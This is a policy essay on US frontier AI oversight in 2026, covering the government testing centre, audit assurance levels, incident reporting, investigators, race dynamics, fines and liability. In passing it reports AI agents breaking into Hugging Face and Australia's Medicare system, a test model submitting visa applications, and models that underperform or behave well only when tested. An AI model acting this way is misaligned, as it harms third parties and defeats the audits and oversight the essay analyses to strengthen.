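Committees in Congress approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The November elections improved the prospects for federal legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which looks possible. President Trump prefers self-policing and could veto a bill. To override him, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, which would be much harder.

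In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks Congress would struggle to override a veto at today's level of concern without diluting the bill. He sees better chances for narrower measures, including protecting model files from theft and tightening controls on chip exports. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches, but thinks they might also attract very large majorities. Congress could attach such measures to bills it has to pass anyway, and they need much less groundwork than licensing.

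Democrats still have to agree among themselves. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, wants his Kill Switch Act passed before then, while Sanders wants a ban. Incoming committee leaders are reportedly resisting a special AI panel that would take over some of their work. AP finds no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

States may act sooner. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. If those states pass their own laws, companies will have more reason to want a single federal standard, and Congress will find it easier to get them to accept a strong one in exchange.

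## Who checks: regulators, evaluators, auditors and accident investigators

A binding AI safety law needs people to set the requirements, check that companies meet them, and find out what went wrong after a failure.

In American aviation, the FAA writes the rules and checks compliance, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. One agency can write rules and check compliance fairly well, because its inspectors soon learn which rules are unclear. But it is poorly placed to investigate accidents, because its own bad rule or careless approval may be the cause. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators had to ask why the FAA had approved the aeroplane, and few people would have trusted the FAA alone to answer. Congress took almost half a century to make accident investigators fully independent.

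The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand documents and testimony, but it can't punish anyone or change a rule. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each one it receives. Courts can't admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and pilots less reason to hide things from it.

Frontier AI developers in the United States still set most of their own requirements. A small government centre and a few private organisations do some of the checking, and no federal body has a standing legal duty to investigate failures.

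### The government evaluators

The small government centre is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, which is modest for this kind of expertise, the money would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. (The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

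The table compares CAISI with other public bodies. The British figures come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The EU and aviation figures are approximate and date from 2024 or 2025.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Legal powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Probably a few dozen | $10 million | None over developers; tests models by agreement |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | None over developers; tests models by agreement |
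| EU AI Office | About 125 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can fine developers and withdraw models |
| FAA, safety staff only | About 7,000 | About $1.8 billion | Can refuse certificates, ground aircraft and seek fines |
| NTSB | About 400 | About $145 million | Can compel evidence, but cannot punish |

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three AI bodies with legal powers over developers, and it could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. It has many other duties, so only some of its staff work on the most capable models.

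Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI spent an amount equal to CAISI's yearly budget about every 12 hours. Developers' spending has grown a lot since then.

The comparison with the FAA makes CAISI look weaker than it is, because the FAA oversees thousands of companies and hundreds of thousands of pilots, while the United States has only about five frontier developers. A regulator for five companies doesn't need 7,000 people. The UK institute is probably a better guide to the size required, and CAISI would need about eight times its present budget to match it.

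CAISI has also had an unstable year. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent agency has run it since. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

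Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but it matters more that CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, which led Congress to ask for an explanation in August. If CAISI published its methods and results, people outside the government could at least see whether a model that the administration cleared did well in the tests, and when a political decision departed from the evidence.

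A statute could give CAISI some protection. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could not abolish the centre by order. Congress would still have to vote the money each year, because authorising funding only permits the spending.

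The centre gets some of its test material from private firms. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). This is a sensible way for a small agency to get specialist help, but it creates a conflict of interest because Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025.

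### Why hiring is slow

A larger budget would not immediately produce more evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialist organisations on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20.

Developers want the same people and can pay them far more. The usual ceiling on US civil-service salaries is a little under $200,000, and an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. Many candidates with the right experience also own shares in a company they would have to examine, and they can't easily sell those shares while the company is private.

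Staff who test whether AI models can help users with weapons may also need security clearances, which can take months. The experience of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, suggests that replacing lost staff is slow. It lost about a third of its workforce, and in September 2026 about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In June the Homeland Security Secretary said that the agency probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year.

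The same article gives some reason for optimism, though. CISA waived its usual hiring limits and has added more than 200 people to its most important roles, and a separate federal programme has hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies. CAISI might need only about a hundred more people. The government could probably find them within a year or two if it offered competitive pay and the staff believed the centre would survive.

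### What a checker needs to see

Even a skilled evaluator will miss a lot if they can only type questions into the public version of a model. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. The difference matters because a hostile user may find a way round the refusal. Evaluators therefore need a version without safeguards to test what the model can do, as well as the version with safeguards to test how well those hold. They also need a way to confirm that the version with safeguards is the one the public gets.

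They also need the training records, which can show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, or trained it in a way that taught it to hide bad behaviour. A full account of how the company used its chips would help show whether it had trained a model it didn't mention.

Information about internal use is just as important. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. The company may control its public product well while its researchers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. It may also protect that product carefully but store the underlying model's files where a thief can reach them. Two components that are safe alone may be dangerous when connected.

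Evaluators of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also need a record of every step. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct won't see a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

A few weeks is enough to run standard tests and try some attacks, but not to repeat the developer's own experiments, read its records and interview its staff. Even if the developer cooperated and CAISI were fully staffed, CAISI could do only a fairly shallow review in the 30 days that President Trump's June 2026 order allows.

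Developers have good reason to limit access because an evaluator who holds a model's files is another target for spies and thieves. Other industries deal with similar risks by having outsiders work on the company's premises, on monitored computers, under strict confidentiality agreements. It may also become possible to run tests inside sealed hardware, so that the evaluator never sees the model's files and the developer never sees the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

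Testing whether a company notices customers who misuse its model works better without the company's help. Evaluators have to open ordinary accounts and misuse the model themselves. This usually breaks the company's terms of service, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for people who do it in good faith.

### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators with such different amounts of access should not all be able to say simply that a company "passed". The main proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means the auditor has seen more and taken less on trust.

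| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can question several versions of one system and read some private documents | In three weeks of tests, the system showed no sign of being reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
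| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records and staff | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and decision | The company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
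| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are the proposal's estimates, and those for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The auditors that developers must hire by 31 December under the White House accord will probably have to start at or near AAL-1, because deeper audits take both auditors and developers months to prepare.

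The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can do the audits, rather than cost. Five AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would cost half of CAISI's budget, but less than a thousandth of what OpenAI alone spent on computing in 2024.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began in an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, which makes it a useful test of the scale. An AAL-1 audit of a public OpenAI product would almost certainly have missed the danger, because it would not have covered internal testing. An AAL-2 auditor might have noticed that the evaluation was poorly isolated, but only if it was among the systems the auditor sampled. An AAL-3 auditor could have examined any system, and so would have had a good chance of finding the weakness if they thought to look for it.

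A higher level mainly protects the public from a company that cheats or makes careless claims, and gives less protection from a model that deceives the company as well. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, an honest developer could show an honest auditor all its records, and both could reach the wrong conclusion. Auditors at AAL-2 are supposed to look for deliberate underperformance, using what they can see of the model's workings, but nobody yet has a dependable way to do this.

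Auditors also need clear criteria or specific claims to audit against. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI has no generally accepted auditing criteria with enough detail, and that companies' own claims are often too vague to verify. An early audit could therefore provide a high level of assurance but reveal little about safety, just as an accountant can certify the books of a company with a terrible business plan.

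Finally, the findings go out of date quickly because a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or filters in an afternoon. The proposal would attach conditions to each finding and downgrade it automatically after a material change, but there is no agreement yet on which changes are material.

Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that carry out or promote audits. They have an interest in seeing more audits, which makes their pessimism about the higher levels more convincing.

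### Inspectors inside the company, or private auditors

The bills before Congress differ on whether government inspectors or private organisations should do the checking.

Government inspectors have several advantages over independent evaluation firms. They can check a model's capabilities against classified intelligence on biological weapons or foreign hackers. The company they inspect doesn't pay them, can't replace them, and can't shut them out if a statute gives them a right of entry. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted the work of independent firms, but the Associated Press notes that the two companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them.

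The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors, usually two, at every American nuclear power plant. They have free access to the site and see how the staff behave on an ordinary day. Inspectors risk coming to think of the plant's employees as colleagues, so the commission moves them to a different plant after seven years at most. An AI agency that did the same would have only about five companies to rotate its inspectors between, and might have to move them sooner.

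The best argument for using private organisations as checkers is that they can pay market salaries and grow faster than a government agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods, and let them compete. Developers could choose whether to join. A developer that joined and met a heightened standard of care could not be sued for damages when customers misused its models.

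Ball would have these bodies oversee the whole company rather than each model, because developers now update their models almost weekly. Company-wide oversight would also cover internal deployment. He adds that a private body could pass safety information between rival developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

Competition among the private bodies could also lower standards. If they all grant the same legal protection, a developer has a reason to choose the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but any safeguard depends on officials who can recognise a poor certificate, so the government would need some experts of its own even if private auditors did nearly all the work.

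Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has when companies are also hiring outside evaluators. Government staff could reasonably test for weapons and cyberattack abilities, where they have secret information, and inspect the auditors' work. Private auditors could do the much larger job of checking records, repeating the developer's tests and interviewing its staff. The government's share would need perhaps a hundred people, which is achievable, and a government without such staff could not run either government testing or private auditing well.

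### The auditor's client

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. This has caused trouble in other fields. After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to set standards for financial auditors and inspect their work.

The formula for fines also applies to auditors. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and would lose five years of work, worth $5 million, by reporting a serious failing. If an oversight board catches one dishonest audit in ten, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to outweigh the gain from keeping quiet, and many audit firms could not afford such a fine. Most auditors care about their reputations and would not make this calculation, but the prospect of losing the work can affect their judgement even if they are not consciously dishonest.

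The small number of developers makes this worse. In other kinds of auditing, a common benchmark is that no client should supply more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. It would need a good deal of other business to stay under the limit. Today's evaluators also depend on developers for early access to the next model, so they face the same pressure even when developers don't pay them.

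There is good experimental evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and someone checks their work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some of these factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and measured some of the pollution again as a check. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

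The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. The auditors also knew exactly what to measure, which AI auditors often don't. Still, the arrangement would be easy to copy. Congress could charge each frontier developer a levy, and CAISI or another body could assign an accredited auditor and pay the fee from that money. A levy of $2 million on each of five developers would pay for an AAL-2 audit of each and leave some money to check the auditors' work.

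Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it wants an accurate audit. But its losses stop at the policy limit, so it has much less reason to care about the likelihood of a catastrophe that would cost far more than any insurer could pay.

Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any one way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they want progress on the question by the end of 2026. In the meantime they propose several weaker protections. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on the other side. Auditors should disclose their financial ties, and their fee must not depend on the result. For AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

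### Creating a profession

California is trying to create this profession with a new register of auditors and SB 813, its framework for verification organisations. The original 2025 bill resembled Ball's proposal because it would have given developers certified by an approved body a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

A register of auditors is useful even if the state has no good way to test their skill. The public can see who the auditors are, and the state can strike off someone who lies. The register would be more useful if it also listed each auditor's clients, shareholdings and past conclusions. But people may take registration as proof of competence. Until there is a proper examination or a record of good work, the state should make clear that it isn't.

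Evaluators have also begun to organise. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard, on conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on the findings. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and keep the terms confidential, so readers of an evaluation often can't tell what the developer prevented the evaluator from seeing or saying. Standard contracts would be an easy improvement, and a legislature could require them now.

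Brundage and colleagues propose graded accreditation for auditors, granted under an independent body that could withdraw it. A law that required audits before there were enough good auditors might make things worse, because companies would hire whoever was available and the public would trust the results. Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028, which leaves some time for more good auditors to become available.

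### Reporting an incident

Even good inspectors will miss things, so a safety regime needs a way to learn from failures. First, someone in authority has to hear about them.

In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government received a report of it on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, discovery took between 32 and 91 days, and the government received the report 10 to 40 days later.

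A legal deadline could have shortened the second delay. California usually allows 15 days after discovery, so the report would have been on time only if the discovery came on or after 26 August. Under New York's 72-hour limit, which is not yet in force, the report would have been late in any case. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These deadlines might not have applied, however. An agent that enters a government computer system without physically hurting anyone or deceiving its own developer might not count as a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53. SB 53 also requires the developer to report to California, but not to the victim, in this case Australia. A better law would cover any serious unauthorised access by an AI agent and require the developer to tell the victim too.

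*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that most countries lacked legal duties to report AI incidents, common categories for incidents and standard reporting procedures. A few legislatures have since created reporting duties, but common categories are needed too. If one company calls an event a breach and another calls the same kind of event a failed test, nobody can count how often it happens.

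The US government has started to build a reporting system without a statute. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by the Director of National Intelligence, warned developers in October that it would not tolerate late notification, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to set up a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, breaches and similar events. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

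Early warning is useful, but threats are a poor way to get people to admit near misses. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, but an AI engineer who sees an agent try to escape and fail has no similar option. If the report goes straight to powerful officials who have promised not to tolerate failures, the engineer's managers may prefer to call the incident a successful test of the safeguards. The law could require reports of actual harm, penalize delays, and offer confidential reporting for everything less serious.

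### Investigating one

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and other outside organisations published reports on what had happened. This was better than leaving OpenAI to explain the episode alone. But no law required OpenAI to give those organisations access or show them everything they asked for, and another developer could refuse.

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House is a modest start on an alternative. Its more than two dozen members plan to use their contacts in industry and government to assess the causes of incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. This may help Congress respond, but the caucus is no substitute for technical investigators who can demand evidence.

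In the Hugging Face case, a statutory investigator modeled on the NTSB could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the agents' records and the exact version of the model as soon as it learned of the break-in. It could have questioned employees under oath and collected evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. It could also have compared the case with incidents at other developers and published recommendations to all of them.

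Unlike aviation investigators, who cannot repeat a crash, AI accident investigators could run the same model through the same events hundreds of times and see how often it did the same thing. They could then change one detail, such as a line in its instructions, to see whether that made a difference. The results would not always be clear, because the model might detect that it was in a reconstruction, and its written reasoning might not be the real cause of what it did.

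The investigator should be separate from CAISI. The centre helps the administration test models before release, so it would sometimes have to investigate a model it had helped to clear. A separate body of a few dozen people could probably handle the present number of serious incidents, though they would come from the same small pool as the evaluators and auditors.

An investigator would not have prevented the first break-in of its kind, and its recommendations would have an effect only if a regulator or the developers acted on them. It also could not start work until somebody noticed that something had gone wrong. In the Medicare case, at least a month passed between the access and its discovery, and no investigator or reporting deadline would have shortened that. To shorten the delay, developers need to monitor what their agents do and review the records promptly. A legislature could require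 this now and have inspectors check it.

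## Why companies would comply: competition, penalties and liability

Monitoring AI agents closely and reviewing their records promptly takes time and money that a less careful rival can spend on building a better model. So even people who sincerely want safe AI may skimp on these checks if they expect their competitors to. A simple game shows how this happens and what a law can do about it.

Suppose two developers can each be careful or rush. The invented numbers below stand for everything a developer cares about, including its profits and its own losses if something goes wrong.

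| | If the other is careful | If the other rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A careful developer gets | 5 | 0 |
| A developer that rushes gets | 6 | 1 |

A developer that rushes gets 6 instead of 5 if the other is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also rushes. Each developer therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

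Suppose a law fines any developer that rushes, and the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) is 2. Rushing then yields 3 instead of 5 if the other developer is careful, and −2 instead of 0 if the other rushes. Being careful still yields 4 and −1 in those cases, so both developers do better by being careful. Any expected fine above 1 has this effect, because rushing gains a developer only 1.

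Neither developer pays the fine, and each gets 5 instead of 1. A company can therefore have selfish reasons to want a law that binds it, as long as the law binds its rivals too. Anthropic made a similar argument in a letter supporting SB 53, writing that without the law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" (quoted in California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

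The result changes if one developer is foreign and the law doesn't apply to it. The bound developer is careful and gets 0, while the foreign one rushes and gets 6. Without the law both would have rushed and got 1, so the law leaves the bound developer 1 worse off and its rival 5 better off. But only one developer now rushes instead of two. If each rushing developer had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would fall from 19 per cent to 10 per cent. The one-sided law makes the public safer, but it gives the bound developer a good reason to lobby against it or move abroad. Both developers would have to be under the same rules to get 5 each.

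In the game, the developers also meet only once. In reality they release models every few months, so each could promise to be careful for as long as the other is. A developer that rushed would then gain 1 today and lose 4 in every later round, which would leave it worse off if it values each round at more than a fifth of the one before. This works only if each developer can see whether the other is being careful, which is a good argument for disclosure laws. The promise also fails if a developer expects to win the race outright, because it would then have no later rounds in which to lose anything.

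### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race that one team wins outright. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

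The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

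Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for races in which each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

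These percentages depend on arbitrary inputs and aren't forecasts, but they show what makes the race more dangerous. More enmity between teams increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

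One possible objection to some disclosure laws is that a report on a model's abilities shows the developer's rivals how close the race is, whereas a report on its safeguards helps them trust it. A regulator could publish the information about safeguards and keep some of the information about abilities confidential, but this probably wouldn't achieve much because developers already advertise their test scores.

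Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 don't know their capabilities, and a law holds one of them to *s* = 1, the other team, choosing its own *s*, wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. At that level it wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster is about 12 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the law.

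The one-sided law does better here than in the two-developer game because a free team needs to undercut a careful rival only slightly, whereas two free teams keep undercutting each other. The bound team wins less often, but even its expected payoff rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because a disaster is much less likely. I would not rely on the exact figures, which come from a very simple model, but they are a reason to doubt the common claim that a one-sided law merely lets the most reckless developer win.

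Both models leave out a lot. They assume that care always slows a developer down, but a company whose agents break into someone else's computers may lose more time than it saved by being careless. They don't include customers, investors or employees, who might punish carelessness. The public isn't a player either, so two developers that are careful enough for their own purposes may still take more risk than everyone else would accept. In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality, the second-place team's AI could also escape.

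### Fines measured in revenue

Whether a real law works like the fine in the game depends on how much a developer gains by rushing. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the EU's maximum fine for a large company at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. If the Commission catches one violation in four, the expected fine is less than three days' revenue. A developer that could release a model a month early, and raise its revenue by a tenth for that month, would gain three days' revenue, slightly more than the expected fine.

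American state fines are much smaller. Illinois has copied New York's limits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table shows the maximum fines for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent revenue | Expected fine if one violation in four is caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days | 2.7 days |
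| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 79 minutes | 20 minutes |
| California; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | 7 minutes |

The one-in-four figure may be too optimistic for the states. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the Attorney General to sue for the fine, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws. California's analysts estimated that if the state's Department of Justice hired staff to enforce SB 53, the cost might start in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which would pay for one or two lawyers.

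Even the harshest fines in the bills before Congress may be too low. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that ignored an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day. The developer in the table earns about $55 million a day, so if most of that came from the model under the order, it could pay the fine and keep the model running. In that case, the government would need a court order as well as the fine.

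Business groups think the fines are already too high. In their joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The complaint is fair for a late form, but a company that skipped a safety test shouldn't get two months to fix that without penalty. A legislature could set small fines for clerical mistakes and base fines for other violations on what the company earned from the model while breaking the law, increased to account for violations that go undetected.

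### How liability would work

Lawsuits by victims could also make carelessness expensive. In an ordinary American negligence case, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts can look beyond what most of an industry does when deciding what is reasonable. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo.

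Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company that skips a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. For example, if a $20 million safeguard would prevent a 1 per cent chance of $5 billion in damage, the expected saving is $50 million and the company should buy it.

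In the two-developer game, a developer therefore could not defend itself by showing that its rival had rushed too. Kierans and colleagues add that courts may treat voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The standards could then have some legal force even if Congress never made them compulsory.

Several federal proposals would go further than negligence. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that people could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of warranty, or under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Developers could not use their terms of service to make customers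 waive these rights. A draft from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn also includes negligence and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act draft targets loss of control more directly, because it would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party, since it had not agreed to take part in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in. If the final text does not require proof of negligence, a company in that position would only have to show that the agents did the damage, not which safeguard OpenAI should have had. Strict liability also makes sense when courts know less than the developer about what care requires, because the developer pays for the harm either way and has to decide for itself which precautions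 are worth the cost.

Senators have also discussed a duty of care that would not depend on a lawsuit. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An official could then act before anyone was hurt, although the official and the developer would still have to argue about which steps were reasonable.

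OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law also supports liability for severe harms and opposes "blanket safe harbors". The Institute for Security and Technology calls this a stance rather than a standard. Congress would still have to decide who could sue, what counts as due care, and whether following the federal rules would protect a developer completely or only help its defence.

### Harms too large to pay for

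Liability works best when the harm is moderate and its cause is clear, but the catastrophes that AI safety laws aim to prevent may meet neither condition.

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will spend at most $100 million to remove the risk, even though spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society as a whole. A damages award also can't reverse a pandemic, and in the worst case no one would survive to sue.

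Causation is also hard to prove. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help, the developer may argue that the terrorist could have found the same information elsewhere, or that another company had altered the model. In their letter on SB 53, the trade associations asked the legislature to specify that a developer's duties don't cover models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. Under nuclear law, by contrast, operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security, according to Kierans and colleagues. A similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to protect their model files from theft.

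Insurance could help to spread these costs, and insurers could charge less to developers with good safeguards. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. If five developers went ten years without one, the yearly risk for each company could still be as high as 6 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule with 50 company-years. The fair price for $1 billion of cover would then be somewhere between almost nothing and $60 million a year. Even this range assumes that future models will be no more dangerous than past ones.

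Congress dealt with the same problem in the nuclear industry through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry the insurance available and capped the industry's liability for an accident at that amount. Today each American nuclear site has about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute afterwards, up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, or about $16 billion in all.

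This arrangement pays victims quickly, and the pool gives each operator a financial interest in how careful the others are. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A pool of AI developers could have a similar effect, because a careful developer that had to help pay for a rival's accidents would have a reason to demand inspections of that rival.

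The cap is a serious weakness, however. Kierans and colleagues note that it limits what the company pays but not the harm. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at nearly $200 billion, about twelve times the American pool. A pool funded by five AI developers would also be much smaller than one funded by the owners of more than 90 reactors, unless each developer contributed billions.

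Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding developers that adopt certified safety practices with a cap on their liability. That could work for accidents that cause a few billion dollars in damage. But developers would have no further financial reason to prevent damage above the cap, so a law that offered one would also need inspections and a power to stop dangerous models.

Liability can also affect what people write down. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that nuclear operators with well-documented safety practices are likely to face less liability and get better insurance. But a company's lawyers may tell engineers not to record their doubts about a model, in case a victim's lawyer finds them. Regulators want honest safety cases, which depend on engineers recording those doubts. Congress has limited the use of aviation accident investigators'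 reports in court, and it could reduce this conflict by doing the same for doubts that a developer promptly reports to the regulator.

### Employees who report violations

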